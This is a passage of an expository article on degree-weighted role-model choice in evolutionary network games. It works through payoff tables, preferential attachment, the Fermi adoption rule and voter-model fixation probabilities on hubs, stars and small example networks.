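# Degree-Weighted Imitation in Network Games: Why Well-Connected Players May Spread Their Strategies More

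## Social dilemmas, networks and imitation

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when individuals copy or inherit successful ones. Much of the literature concerns cooperation, often studied by simulation. The researcher places players on a network, has each play a simple game with its neighbours, and lets them copy one another's behaviour round after round until the share of cooperators settles. In most of these models, a player is equally likely to copy any of its neighbours. Ren, Wang and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation induced by preferential learning* (2006), instead gave players a preference for neighbours with many ties, because leaders in real communities usually deal with many people. This preference could help or harm cooperation, since a well-connected player can spread either cooperation or defection to a large part of its surroundings.

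### The games

In a social dilemma, individuals gain by not contributing, although all would be better off if everyone contributed. In the standard models, a player either cooperates or defects, and treats all its neighbours alike.

In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators each earn a reward R and two defectors each earn a punishment P. When a cooperator meets a defector, the defector earns the temptation T and the cooperator earns the "sucker's payoff" S. The dilemma arises when T > R > P > S. Simulation studies often replace these four payoffs with a single parameter b, between 1 and 2. A defector earns b from a cooperator, two cooperators earn 1 each, and all other payoffs are 0. Researchers call this version "weak" because P and S are equal, so a cooperator who meets a defector loses nothing by cooperating (Perc and Szolnoki, 2009, *Coevolutionary games*).

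The one-parameter game leaves out the exploited cooperator's loss, so its results probably overstate cooperation a little. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, varied T and S separately and found that this loss, a negative S, deters cooperation more than a high temptation T does.

The snowdrift game is milder. Two drivers sit on either side of a snowdrift, and each would rather stay in the car while the other shovels, but shovelling alone still beats spending the night there. The usual payoffs are 1 + r for a defector who meets a cooperator, 1 for each of two cooperators, 1 − r for a cooperator who meets a defector, and 0 for each of two defectors, with r between 0 and 1. Here is what a player with four neighbours earns in each game, with b = 1.5 and r = 0.5:

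| Cooperating neighbours | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate | Prisoner's dilemma: defect | Snowdrift: cooperate | Snowdrift: defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma defecting is never the worse choice, but in the snowdrift game it gives a lower payoff than cooperating once more than half of the neighbours defect. The games also differ in a "well-mixed" population, which has no network and where everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else. Cooperators die out there in the prisoner's dilemma. In the snowdrift game the population settles at the mixture where both strategies have the same payoff. The share x of cooperators then satisfies x + (1 − x)(1 − r) = x(1 + r), which gives x = 1 − r.

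The public goods game extends the problem to groups. Each cooperator in a group of m players pays a cost c into a pot, and defectors pay nothing. The pot is multiplied by an enhancement factor, also written r but unrelated to the r of the snowdrift game, and shared equally among all m players. *Evolutionary Games defined at the Network Mesoscale* (Gómez-Gardeñes, Romance and colleagues, 2010) gives a defector's earnings in a group with x cooperators as rxc/m and a cooperator's as rxc/m − c. Suppose three of five players cooperate, with r = 3 and c = 1. The pot grows from 3 to 9 and each player receives 1.8, which leaves a cooperator with 0.8 after paying the cost. If one cooperator defected instead, the pot would grow only to 6, but that player would earn 1.2. Yet each player earns 2 if all five cooperate and nothing if all five defect.

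Public goods games on networks usually have one group for each player, made up of that player and its neighbours, and *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues, 2026) also defines groups this way. A player with k neighbours therefore takes part in k + 1 games, so one with 20 neighbours takes part in 21. If cooperating costs one unit per game, that player contributes 21 units a round. If it costs one unit per person, the player spreads a single unit over all 21 games. The groups also differ in size, which affects the return on contributing, because a contributor gets back r/m of each unit it puts into a group of size m. With r = 4, it gets back 1.33 units in a group of three, which is more than it put in, so there is no dilemma. In a group of 21 it gets back only 0.19, so the dilemma is severe.

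These groups are also the modeller's invention. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues had data on scientific collaborations, where the real groups are the teams that wrote papers together. Their simulations produced more cooperation when players met in those teams than when the groups were derived from the co-author network in the usual way.

### Degree, hubs and the growth of a network

A network is a set of players together with the ties between them. A player's degree, k, is the number of its neighbours, and a hub is a player whose degree is far above the average. On a square grid, where everyone has four neighbours, there are no hubs. Most work on influential players uses a network that has them by construction, the one that the physicists Barabási and Albert, in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999), introduced. A BA network, as researchers call it, grows as follows:

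1. Start with a small number of members. Ren and colleagues start with two, joined by a tie.
2. Add a newcomer, who brings a fixed number m of ties (two, in Ren and colleagues' simulations).
3. Attach each of these ties to a different existing member, choosing member i with probability k_i/Σk, that is, its own degree divided by the sum of everybody's degrees.
4. Go back to step 2 until the network is large enough.

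Step 3 is preferential attachment. If the network has four members, and A and B have three ties each while C and D have two each, the degrees add up to 10. The newcomer's first tie therefore goes to A with probability 0.3 and to C with probability 0.2. This small advantage compounds, because each tie A gains raises its chance of gaining the next. Barabási and Albert calculated that a member who joined at step t_i has a degree of about m√(t/t_i) at step t. With m = 2, a member who joined at step 10 has about 20 ties by step 1,000, while one who joined at step 250 has about four.

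The resulting share of members with degree k is 2m²/k³, so members with twice the degree are one-eighth as common. This share falls more slowly than in ordinary random networks, where very high degrees practically never occur. The share with at least k ties is about m²/k². In a network of 5,000 players with m = 2, the size that Ren and colleagues used, the average player has four ties, roughly 50 players have 20 or more, and perhaps two have over 100.

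Growth and preferential attachment both matter. When Barabási and Albert kept growth but let newcomers attach to any member with equal chance, the hubs disappeared. When they kept the preference but fixed the number of members, the network kept gaining ties until every member was connected to every other. In simulations where the chance of attachment was proportional to a power of the degree, k^α, they found the power-law degree distribution only at α = 1.

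Barabási and Albert fitted the same kind of curve to two real networks, film actors who had appeared together and links between web pages, and for citations between scientific papers they used a result from Redner (1998). The exponents were 2.3, 2.1 and 3 respectively, so the model's exponent of 3 does not hold for all real networks. In the model, the oldest members have the most ties and tend to be tied to one another, which affects cooperation. Santos and colleagues simulated the dilemmas on BA networks, with players adding up their earnings over all their games, and cooperators eliminated defectors across the whole range of the snowdrift game. Cooperation did less well when players had the same degrees but randomly arranged ties, so ties between cooperating hubs can evidently help sustain cooperation.

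The idea behind preferential attachment is older than the network model. Simon (1955), in *On a class of skew distribution functions*, noticed that word frequencies in prose and the number of papers per scientist have similarly lopsided distributions, and conjectured that the same probability mechanism produces both. In his model, a growing collection gains an item of a new type with probability ρ and otherwise adds to an existing type, with larger types more likely to grow. Dodds (2017) gives the exponent of the resulting distribution as 1 + 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is one half, the exponent is 3, as in the BA network, where every new tie joins a newcomer to an established member.

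The idea entered network research through the study of citations. Price's *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976) started from the observation that a paper with many citations is more likely to gain another than a paper with few. In his version, success raises the chance of further success, but a lack of success does not lower it. The review *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) lists Price's work among the network models that already contained preferential attachment.

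The sociologist Robert Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) is less closely related in its mathematics but more closely related in its subject. Drawing on interviews with Nobel laureates, Merton described how eminent scientists receive disproportionate credit for their contributions while unknown ones receive too little for comparable work. He named the effect after the verse in Matthew's Gospel about giving to those who already have. He also proposed that the scientific community notices a finding more readily when a high-ranking scientist presents it. This hypothesis concerns whose example gets attention, so it is closer to the copying of behaviour than to the forming of ties.

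None of this shows that newcomers to real networks look for popular members. Vazquez (2026), in *Local network growth*, argues that preferential attachment is only the large-scale result of local rules. Suppose a newcomer picks a member at random and then forms a tie with one of that member's neighbours. Hubs are chosen often because they are neighbours of many members, even though the newcomer never compares anyone's degree. An uneven distribution of ties is therefore weak evidence that people prefer well-connected members and no evidence that they copy them.

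### Copying in two steps

After each round of games, players may change strategy. In *Evolutionary games on graphs* (2007), a long review of the field, Szabó and Fáth distinguish imitation rules by whom a player imitates and with what probability. The neighbour a player picks for comparison is its role model, and the decision whether to copy the role model's strategy is the adoption step. A player who declines keeps its old strategy until the next opportunity. The role model's strategy does not change in either case.

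For the adoption step many models use the Fermi function, a formula that Perc and Szolnoki credit to Szabó and Tőke (1998):

probability of copying = 1 / (1 + exp[(own payoff − role model's payoff)/K])

K is the noise level. Suppose a player earned 2, its role model earned 3, and K is 0.5. The term in square brackets is −2, exp(−2) is about 0.135, and the player copies with probability 1/1.135, or 88%. If the payoffs were swapped, it would still copy its lower-earning neighbour 12% of the time. Lowering K to 0.1 makes the player practically certain to end up with the higher-earning strategy. Raising it to 5 reduces the 88% to 55%, close to a coin toss. Modellers want some noise because people misjudge, experiment and see other people's earnings imperfectly.

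Perc and Szolnoki warn that the formula works unevenly when players' degrees differ. A hub that adds up its earnings over 60 games may be 50 points ahead of a neighbour with three ties, which makes the outcome virtually certain at a K of 0.5. The same K leaves real uncertainty between two players of low degree. Ren and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing each player's accumulated payoff by its degree before the comparison, which gives an averaged payoff.

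Under another rule, proportional imitation, a player copies a role model only if that role model has a higher payoff, and does so with a probability proportional to the payoff difference. In some models, each player copies the neighbour with the highest payoff, so there is no separate choice of role model for degree to influence.

Under all of these rules, a player can only adopt a strategy that a neighbor already uses. If the last cooperator in a finite population switches, cooperation cannot return unless the model includes random experimentation. Simulations therefore usually begin with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, placed at random, and run for a long time. Ren and colleagues ran 20,000 rounds, measured the cooperation level as the average share of cooperators over the last 10,000, and repeated the procedure 20 times for each setting.

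Modellers have paid much more attention to the adoption step than to the choice of role model. Szabó and Fáth describe picking a neighbour at random as the standard procedure, and it remains common. Manfredi and colleagues, for instance, let each player weigh earnings against conformity with its neighbourhood in its own proportion, but still have everyone draw the role model at random. Under this uniform choice, a player with ten neighbours picks each of them a tenth of the time, whether the neighbour is a hub or has only two ties. Ren and colleagues instead made a neighbour's chance of selection proportional to its degree raised to a power α, and used the Fermi function to determine whether the player copies.

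## The degree-weighted rule for choosing whom to copy

Under degree-weighted choice, player i picks neighbour j as its role model with probability

k_j^α / Σ_l k_l^α

Here k_j is the degree of neighbour j, α is the influence exponent, and the sum runs over all of i's neighbours. Each neighbour's weight is its degree raised to the power α, and its chance of being selected is its share of the total weight.

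Suppose a player has four neighbours, with 20, 4, 2 and 2 ties. At α = 1 the weights are simply the degrees, which add up to 28, so the player picks the hub with probability 20/28, or 0.71. At α = 2 the weights are 400, 16, 4 and 4, and the probability rises to 400/424, or 0.94. The same calculation for other values of α gives:

| α | Neighbour with 20 ties | Neighbour with 4 ties | Each neighbour with 2 ties |
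|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | under 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| −1 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 5 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

At α = 0 every weight is 1, so the player chooses uniformly at random. As α rises, the player picks its best-connected neighbour, the hub, more often. At α = 5, a value that Ren and colleagues used in one of their simulations, it picks someone else only about once in 3,000 rounds. Negative values reverse the preference. At α = −1, the player picks the hub 4% of the time and each of the two least-connected neighbours 38% of the time.

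The probabilities depend only on the ratios between degrees. The player is (20/4)^α times as likely to pick the hub as the neighbour with four ties, whoever its other neighbours are, which is 5 times as likely at α = 1 and 25 times at α = 2. If all four neighbours had ten times as many ties, the probabilities would stay the same. If they all had equal degrees, as on a square grid, the player would choose uniformly at any α, so the rule makes a difference only on networks where degrees vary.

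A hub's chance of being picked also depends on the degrees of the player's other neighbours. If the neighbour with four ties had 20 instead, the player would pick each of its two hubs with probability 20/44, or 0.45, at α = 1. Two neighbours may also pick each other at different rates. In the original example, if the degrees of the hub's 20 neighbours add up to 100, the hub picks this player, who has four ties, only 4% of the time at α = 1, while the player picks the hub 71% of the time.

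These are only the chances of picking each role model, and the player might not copy the one it picks. Suppose the hub has the other strategy and earns enough for the player to copy it with probability 0.88, as in the earlier Fermi function example. The player then switches in 63% of rounds at α = 1, compared with 22% under uniform choice.

### What the exponent measures

Economists use the same mathematics to describe how people choose among products or places to live. In *Choosing to Grow a Graph*, Overgoor, Benson and Ugander (2018) applied it to how network ties form. In their framework, each option has a fixed appeal plus a random element, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. If the appeal is α·log k and the random elements follow a standard Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing an option is its k^α divided by the sum of k^α over all options.

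In imitation, then, α measures how strongly degree affects the choice of role model relative to all other influences, which the model treats as chance. When α is near 0, players may still be choosing role models carefully, for reasons unrelated to degree, such as kinship or trust. Because appeal rises with the logarithm of degree, going from 2 ties to 4 adds as much appeal as going from 20 to 40.

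This power form is a convenient assumption because a single number covers uniform choice, a preference for hubs and a preference for low-degree neighbours. Real people might only notice whether somebody is popular, in which case a neighbour with 40 ties would attract no more attention than one with 20. Overgoor and colleagues also describe a more flexible method, which estimates a separate weight for each degree. When they used it to study how ties form, the weights followed a nearly linear trend. That supports the power form for growing networks, but it is not evidence about imitation. To test the form for imitation, a researcher would need to know which neighbours a person could have looked to and which one they did look to, including the cases where no copying followed.

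### Where the rule came from

Two of the four physicists who proposed the rule, Wen-Xu Wang and Bing-Hong Wang, had already used the same expression to route data packets through a network. In *Efficient routing on scale-free networks based on local information*, Yin, Wang and colleagues simulated this on a BA network of 1,000 nodes. A node delivered a packet directly if the destination was one of its neighbours. Otherwise it forwarded the packet to a neighbour with probability proportional to that neighbour's k^α. They wanted a local rule because no node in a large, changing network can store the shortest path to every other node.

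The network in those simulations could handle the most traffic at α ≈ −1, because each node could forward only ten packets per time step and the hubs became congested at higher values. Here α was a setting that an engineer could adjust. It came to represent status or influence only in the later use of the formula.

The routing paper may also explain a misprint in Ren and colleagues' formula. Yin and colleagues used the subscript i for the neighbour that receives the packet, so k_i belongs in the numerator. Ren and colleagues used i for the player who is choosing, but they also printed k_i in the numerator. For the player in the example, who has four ties, the printed formula would give every neighbour a probability of 4/28 at α = 1, and the four probabilities would add up to only 0.57. Their text makes clear that the choice is meant to depend on the neighbour's degree.

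In a paper posted in March 2006, Ren and colleagues objected that people may not choose a neighbour to learn from completely at random. They gave two reasons for weighting the choice by degree. First, the success of Barabási and Albert's model suggested to them that "rich gets richer" is a common pattern in nature and society. Second, they argued that a person's number of ties reflects status, because leaders interact with many people, and that people of high status have more influence.

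The argument from status is the better of the two. If people pay more attention to those of high status, and if status goes with having many ties, then α should be positive, though ties may not be a fair measure of status. The "rich gets richer" argument is about how some people come to have more ties than others, but in Ren and colleagues' simulations nobody gains or loses a tie. They cited no data on whom people copy. They also tested negative values of α for comparison, but didn't suggest when people would prefer to learn from the least connected.

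Two papers used the rule in 2009. In *Evolutionary games on scale-free networks with a preferential selection mechanism*, Du, Cao and colleagues (2009) wanted to represent some individuals having more influence than others, so they measured a neighbour's influence as k^α, where k is the neighbour's degree. They studied the same two games as Ren and colleagues.

The other paper, *Diversity-optimized cooperation on complex networks* (2009), instead looks for the conditions that produce the most cooperation. Each player in its model has a weight proportional to its degree raised to the power α. All players have the same weight at α = 0, and the weights differ more as α moves away from 0. In the simulations, cooperation was highest at a particular value of α. Any value is worth trying when the aim is to maximize cooperation, but a model of how people actually imitate needs the value that fits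 their behaviour.

Some later models weight the choice by something other than degree. In *Reputation assimilation mechanism for sustaining cooperation* (2025), for example, players are more likely to pick neighbours with good reputations, and a parameter λ sets the strength of this preference. At λ = 0 the choice is uniform, as it is at α = 0. Unlike degrees in Ren and colleagues' model, reputations change as the game goes on.

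### How the rule differs from preferential attachment

At α = 1 the rule has the same form as preferential attachment. Beyond this formula, the two processes have little in common.

In Barabási and Albert's model, a newcomer's choice creates a permanent tie, whereas a player's choice of role model in the imitation model lasts only one round. Growing Ren and colleagues' network of 5,000 players takes about 10,000 choices, but running one simulation on it takes 100 million, because every player chooses in each of 20,000 rounds.

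The two rules also differ in who can be chosen. A newcomer to a BA network can attach to any existing member, so the sum in the formula runs over the whole network. A player looking for a role model can pick only somebody to whom it already has a tie. Vazquez argues that real newcomers need not survey everybody, but they still form ties they did not have before. In Overgoor and colleagues' version of the growth rule, the options exclude everybody to whom the chooser already has a tie, so the two sets of options do not overlap.

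Estimates of α from studies of how networks grow depend on the options people are choosing among. On the photo-sharing site Flickr, Overgoor and colleagues found that degree mattered much less in the choice of new contacts once they allowed for people's tendency to connect with friends of friends. An exponent estimated from new ties could therefore be quite wrong for choices among existing neighbours.

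The most important difference is that degrees grow only in Barabási and Albert's model, where well-connected members gain ties fastest. In the imitation model, the hub keeps its 20 ties throughout, so the player in the example picks it with probability 0.71 in every round, however many players have already copied its strategy.

Being copied can still change a hub's payoff. Once its neighbours have copied it, a cooperating hub earns more because it has more cooperating neighbours, and a defecting hub earns less because it has fewer cooperators to exploit. These changes affect the adoption step but not the choice of role model. Degree-weighted choice therefore has no rich-get-richer feedback. It borrows a formula from Barabási and Albert but not their growth process.

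The exponent also has different effects in the two models. In a growing network, it determines what kind of network forms. Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz, in *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks*, solved a model in which each newcomer forms one tie. They found a power-law distribution of degrees only when the chance of attachment is proportional to degree, which means an exponent of 1. Very high degrees are much rarer when the exponent is lower, while a higher exponent leaves a single member with ties to nearly all the others. At an exponent of 3, their formula gives a 27% chance that every newcomer attaches to the very first member.

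In the imitation model, by contrast, a researcher can raise α from 0 to 5 without changing the network. The probabilities in the table change smoothly, including at α = 1. Barabási and Albert's reason for singling out that value, the power law, therefore does not apply to the choice of role models.

Wu, Xu and colleagues build feedback into imitation in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game with dynamic preferential selection*. Each player keeps a separate weight for each neighbour, which sets the chance of picking that neighbour for comparison. All the weights start at 1. When a player compares itself with a neighbour who has the other strategy, that neighbour's weight rises by a fixed percentage if the player copies it and falls by the same percentage if not. With four neighbours and a change of 10%, the chance of picking a given neighbour starts at 25% and reaches 46% after the player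 has copied it ten times, provided the other weights have not changed. All the players in these simulations have the same number of neighbours, so degree-weighted choice would have had no effect.

A model can also include network growth without weighting imitation by degree. Three of the physicists who proposed degree-weighted choice took this approach soon afterwards in *Interplay between evolutionary game and network structure*, by Ren, Wu and colleagues. Newcomers arrive with three ties each and prefer to link to members with high accumulated payoffs. The game is the snowdrift game, in which no encounter produces a loss, so members with many ties tend to earn more in total and attract more newcomers. This is a rich-get-richer process. But players choose role models uniformly from their neighbours, so a hub's extra ties don't make its neighbours more likely to pick it than their other neighbours.

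## How often a well-connected player is copied

The probabilities in the last section are for one player choosing a role model among its neighbours. A hub has many neighbours, and each of them chooses a role model every round, so the hub's total influence depends on all of their choices. We first leave aside payoffs and the adoption step and count how often a player's neighbours consult it, meaning that they pick it as their role model.

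### Consultations in one round

Under uniform choice, a neighbour i with k_i ties consults player j with probability 1/k_i. The expected number of consultations that j receives in a round is therefore

Σ 1/k_i

where the sum runs over j's neighbours. A hub with 20 neighbours who have four ties each can expect five consultations a round, and a player with two such neighbours can expect half of one. The average over the whole population is exactly one, because everybody consults one neighbour.

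How often a player is consulted depends on its neighbours' degrees as well as their number. If a player has three neighbours with no other ties, all three must consult it every round. If its three neighbours have 20 ties each, they consult it only 0.15 times per round on average.

The sum simplifies when neighbours' degrees are unrelated to the player's own. Let P(k) be the share of players with degree k and let ⟨k⟩ be the average degree. A randomly chosen tie leads to a player of degree k with probability kP(k)/⟨k⟩, because a player with twice as many ties is at the end of twice as many. The average of 1/k over the ends of ties is then Σ (1/k) · kP(k)/⟨k⟩, which is 1/⟨k⟩. A player with k_j neighbours is therefore consulted about k_j/⟨k⟩ times a round. In a BA network where the average player has four ties, a hub with 100 ties is consulted roughly 25 times a round. Hubs therefore have more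 influence than other players, even though each player chooses uniformly among its neighbours.

Degree-weighted choice adds to this advantage, because neighbour i now consults j with probability k_j^α/Σ_l k_l^α. If degrees are again unrelated, the sum is on average k_i⟨k^(1+α)⟩/⟨k⟩, and adding up over j's neighbours gives an estimate of

k_j^(1+α) / ⟨k^(1+α)⟩

consultations a round. Baronchelli, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010), in *Voter models on weighted networks*, used the same approximation for the same way of choosing a neighbour, although they called the exponent θ and had no payoffs in their model.

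In the network of 5,000 players that Ren and colleagues used, the largest hub has about 140 ties and ⟨k²⟩ is about 34, according to the approximate degree distribution given earlier. At α = 1, a player with 20 ties is then consulted about 12 times a round on average, compared with five under uniform choice. A player with two ties is consulted 0.12 times instead of 0.5.

For the biggest hubs, however, the estimate exceeds k_j, the number of neighbours, which is the most consultations a player can receive in a round. For example, it gives a hub with 100 ties 294 consultations. This happens when k_j^α exceeds ⟨k^(1+α)⟩. In this network at α = 1, that means players with more than 34 ties, of whom there are about 17.

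The error comes from replacing each chooser's own sum of neighbours' degrees with an average. The degrees of a two-tie player's neighbours add up to 17 on average. If one of those neighbours is the hub with 100 ties, the actual sum is over 100, and the chance of picking the hub is just under 1. Dividing 100 by 17 instead gives almost 6, which can't be a probability.

A higher α does not help every well-connected player. When α is so large that players almost always consult their best-connected neighbour, a player with 15 ties is almost never consulted if each of its neighbours also has a tie to someone with 30.

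### Whose strategy lasts

A hub that receives 25 consultations a round also consults one neighbour itself. If it copies that neighbour, it starts to spread the neighbour's strategy instead of its old one. Finding out whose strategy lasts requires following the copying over many rounds.

The simplest setting for this is the voter model, in which players ignore payoffs when copying. At each step, a randomly chosen player adopts the strategy of a randomly chosen neighbour. Sood, Antal and Redner (2007) solved the model in *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks* by finding a quantity that stays constant on average.

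Write η(x) = 1 if player x cooperates and η(x) = 0 if it defects. In a population of N players, the model picks x with probability 1/N, and x then picks each neighbour y with probability 1/k_x. The expected change in η(x) in one step is therefore

(1/N) Σ_y (1/k_x) [η(y) − η(x)]

where the sum covers x's neighbours. Adding this up over all players does not give zero in general, because of the factor 1/k_x. So the expected number of cooperators can drift, even though neither strategy has any advantage. But if each player's change is first multiplied by its degree, the factor disappears. Every tie then appears twice in the total, once as η(y) − η(x) and once as η(x) − η(y), and the two cancel. The sum of k_x·η(x), which is the number of ties that cooperators have, thus stays constant on average.

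In a finite connected network, this process ends with everybody holding the same strategy. The cooperators' ties then make up either all of the total or none of it. For the average to stay where it started, the probability that cooperation takes over must equal the cooperators' initial share of all ties. A strategy that starts with a single player of degree k therefore has a fixation probability of

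k / (N⟨k⟩)

Among 5,000 players with four ties on average, the figure is 0.5% for a hub with 100 ties and 0.01% for a player with two. In a network without hubs, it would be 0.02% for everyone. Unlike the estimate of consultations, this result needs no assumption about neighbours' degrees.

In *Evolutionary dynamics on degree-heterogeneous graphs*, Antal, Redner and Sood give the intuition that somebody is likely to ask a well-connected individual for an opinion before that individual asks anybody else. They also give one strategy a small, constant advantage by letting the players who hold it skip a fraction s of their opportunities to change. The strategy's probability of fixation is still proportional to the degree of the player who starts with it. With s = 0.01 in the same population of 5,000, their formula gives a probability of about 11% if the strategy starts with the hub and about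 0.2% if it starts with the player with two ties. In a game, however, a strategy's advantage is not constant, because it depends on what the neighbours do.

The result can also be found by going backwards in time. A player's present strategy came from the neighbour it last copied, who had copied it from another neighbour, and so on. This chain of sources is a random walk through the network. The survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) describes the voter model as the exact "dual" of a set of random walks that merge when they meet. The probability that a strategy held far in the future goes back to player j is the share of time that a long random walk spends at j, or j's long-run weight. Biologists call this quantity reproductive value, a term that goes back to R. A. Fisher. Maciejewski's *Reproductive Value in Graph-structured Populations* (2013) showed that it is proportional to degree when a neighbour's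 offspring replaces an individual who dies, which is the biological equivalent of copying.

Whether players take turns or all copy at once matters little for these weights, except in bipartite networks, whose members can be divided into two groups with ties only between the groups. *Opinion Dynamics* notes that the guarantee of eventual agreement applies to networks that are not bipartite. In a star, where all the other players are tied only to one hub, a cooperating hub surrounded by defectors would swap strategies with them every round without end if all players copied at once. Updating one player at a time prevents this, and so does an adoption step in which players sometimes keep their old strategy.

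### Adding the preference for hubs

The same argument works for degree-weighted choice. Multiplying the top and bottom of player i's choice probability, k_j^α/Σ_l k_l^α, by k_i^α changes nothing, but gives

(k_i k_j)^α / Σ_l (k_i k_l)^α

The choice is now the same as if every tie had a weight, (k_i k_j)^α, and the player picked among its ties in proportion to their weights. The weight of a tie is the same from either end. On a network with such symmetric weights, a random walk spends time at each player in proportion to the total weight of that player's ties, a standard result that *Transient amplifiers of selection and reducers of fixation for death-Birth updating* (2019) uses for biological replacement. Player i's long-run weight is therefore proportional to

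k_i^α Σ_l k_l^α

where the sum covers i's neighbours. Gómez-Gardeñes and Latora (2007), in *Entropy Rate of Diffusion Processes on Complex Networks*, had already derived this expression for a walker that prefers well-connected nodes, with no copying involved.

The voter model's argument shows that the long-run weight also governs copying. Multiplying each player's expected change by the expression above cancels the sum over neighbours in the denominator of the choice probability. Each tie then contributes (k_x k_y)^α [η(y) − η(x)] from one end and its negative from the other, so the total is zero. Without payoffs, a player's long-run weight is therefore the fixation probability of a strategy that starts with that player alone.

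At α = 0 the expression reduces to the player's degree, as in the voter model. For other values, the neighbours' degrees matter too. Two players with ten ties each have the same long-run weight under uniform choice. At α = 1, if one player's neighbours average eight ties and the other's average four, the first player has twice the weight of the second. A preference for hubs therefore benefits players who are tied to hubs, because the hubs sometimes copy their strategies and then spread them.

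If neighbours' degrees are unrelated, the sum is proportional to k_i and the long-run weight is proportional to k_i^(1+α). Baronchelli and colleagues obtained this power law, and *Voter Model with Arbitrary Degree Dependence* (Fotouhi and Rabbat, 2013) gives a general version in which a neighbour's weight can be any function of its degree. In Baronchelli and colleagues' simulations on networks of 1,000 players, fixation probabilities followed the predicted power of the degree for exponents of 0 and 1.

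As α becomes very large, the tie with the largest product of degrees outweighs all the others combined. The two players at its ends then each have a long-run weight of nearly one half, and everybody else has almost none. If several ties have the same largest product, the players at their ends share the weight.

### Two small networks

α has no effect on a star, even though a star is the most unequal network. Suppose the hub has ten outer players around it. Each outer player can consult only the hub, so the hub receives ten consultations a round whatever α is. The outer players each have one tie, so the hub picks each of them a tenth of the time. Every tie has the same weight, 10^α, and the hub is at one end of each, so it has half of the total. A strategy that starts at the hub takes over with probability 1/2, and one that starts at a particular outer player takes over with probability 1/20.

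Fotouhi and Rabbat considered this a defect of the model, since one would expect a central figure to have better than even odds. They suggested giving players "confidence", so that each player also counts its own strategy, weighted by its own degree, among those it might adopt. With ten outer players and α = 1, the hub then keeps its own strategy half of the time, while an outer player keeps its own only one time in 11. The hub's long-run weight rises to 20/31, or 0.65.

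Without such confidence, no player can have a long-run weight above one half. Each tie divides its weight equally between its two ends, so a player has half the total weight if they are at one end of every tie, and less otherwise. A strategy that starts with a single player therefore has at most an even chance of taking over, no matter how strongly players prefer hubs, unless it also earns a higher payoff.

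The choice of α matters in a network of two triangles that share one player. The shared player has four ties and each outer player has two, one to the shared player and one to the other outer player in its triangle. An outer player consults the shared player with probability 1/2 under uniform choice and 4/6 at α = 1. Together, the four outer players consult the shared player an average of 2 times a round under uniform choice and about 2.67 times at α = 1.

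At α = 1, each of the shared player's four ties has weight 4 × 2 = 8, and the tie within each outer pair has weight 2 × 2 = 4. The shared player's ties add up to 32, and the total over all players, counting every tie from both ends, is 80. The shared player's long-run weight is therefore 32/80, or 0.40, up from 1/3 under uniform choice. For any α, it is 1/(2 + 2^(−α)).

| α | Consultations of the shared player | Estimate from degrees alone | Its long-run weight | Estimate from degrees alone |
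|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3.20 | 3.33 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 3.88 | 4.71 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

The estimates, which assume unrelated degrees, are good for consultations up to α = 2, but at α = 5 they give the shared player more consultations than it has neighbours. For the long-run weight, they become inaccurate at much smaller α, and by α = 5 they suggest that the shared player's strategy would almost always win, when its chance is just under one half. This network is tiny, and the estimates do better on large networks with moderate α, but there too a player's consultations cannot exceed its number of neighbours and its long-run weight cannot exceed one half.

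The shared player's long-run weight is also lower than its share of consultations. Under uniform choice it receives two of the five consultations in a round, or 40%, but its long-run weight is 33%. It copies an outer player whenever it chooses, so some of what it passes on came from the others.

### When players push their strategy instead

All of this depends on the direction of copying. In the invasion process, a randomly chosen player imposes its strategy on a randomly chosen neighbour. This is equivalent to the voter model when every player has the same degree. On a star with ten outer players, however, the hub can impose its strategy on only one neighbour a round, while all ten neighbours impose theirs on the hub.

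Sood and colleagues found the conserved quantity for this case too. Player y changes its neighbour x with probability 1/(N·k_y), since the model picks y with probability 1/N and y then picks x with probability 1/k_y. If each player's expected change is divided by that player's own degree, the changes at the two ends of every tie cancel. The fixation probability is then proportional to 1/k, so the strategies of the least connected players are the most likely to last.

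They also considered a rule that picks a random tie and lets either end copy the other with equal probability. A cooperator is then as likely to convert its neighbour as the neighbour is to convert it, whatever their degrees, and every player has a fixation probability of 1/N. For the two small networks, the three rules give:

| Rule | Long-run weight proportional to | Hub of the star | Shared player of the triangles |
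|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a random neighbour | k | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Pick a random tie | the same for everybody | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Push onto a random neighbour | 1/k | 0.01 | 0.11 |

When players push their strategies onto neighbours, a preference for well-connected neighbours makes a hub's strategy less likely to take over. Baronchelli and colleagues found that if players target neighbours of degree k with probability proportional to k^α, the fixation probability of a strategy that starts at a player of degree k falls as 1/k^(1+α), because hubs are replaced even more often. At α = −1, their approximation gives every player the same weight under both copying and pushing.

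In real networks, players probably both copy their neighbours and push their own strategies onto them. *Mixed updating in structured populations* (Brewster, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a process in which, at each step, a player copies a neighbour's strategy with probability δ and otherwise pushes its own strategy onto a neighbour. If copying and pushing are equally frequent, a strategy without any advantage has a fixation probability of exactly 1/N wherever it starts, on any network. This is because, for two neighbours x and y, the chance that x takes over y's strategy is (1/2N)(1/k_x + 1/k_y), and the chance that y takes over x's is the same.

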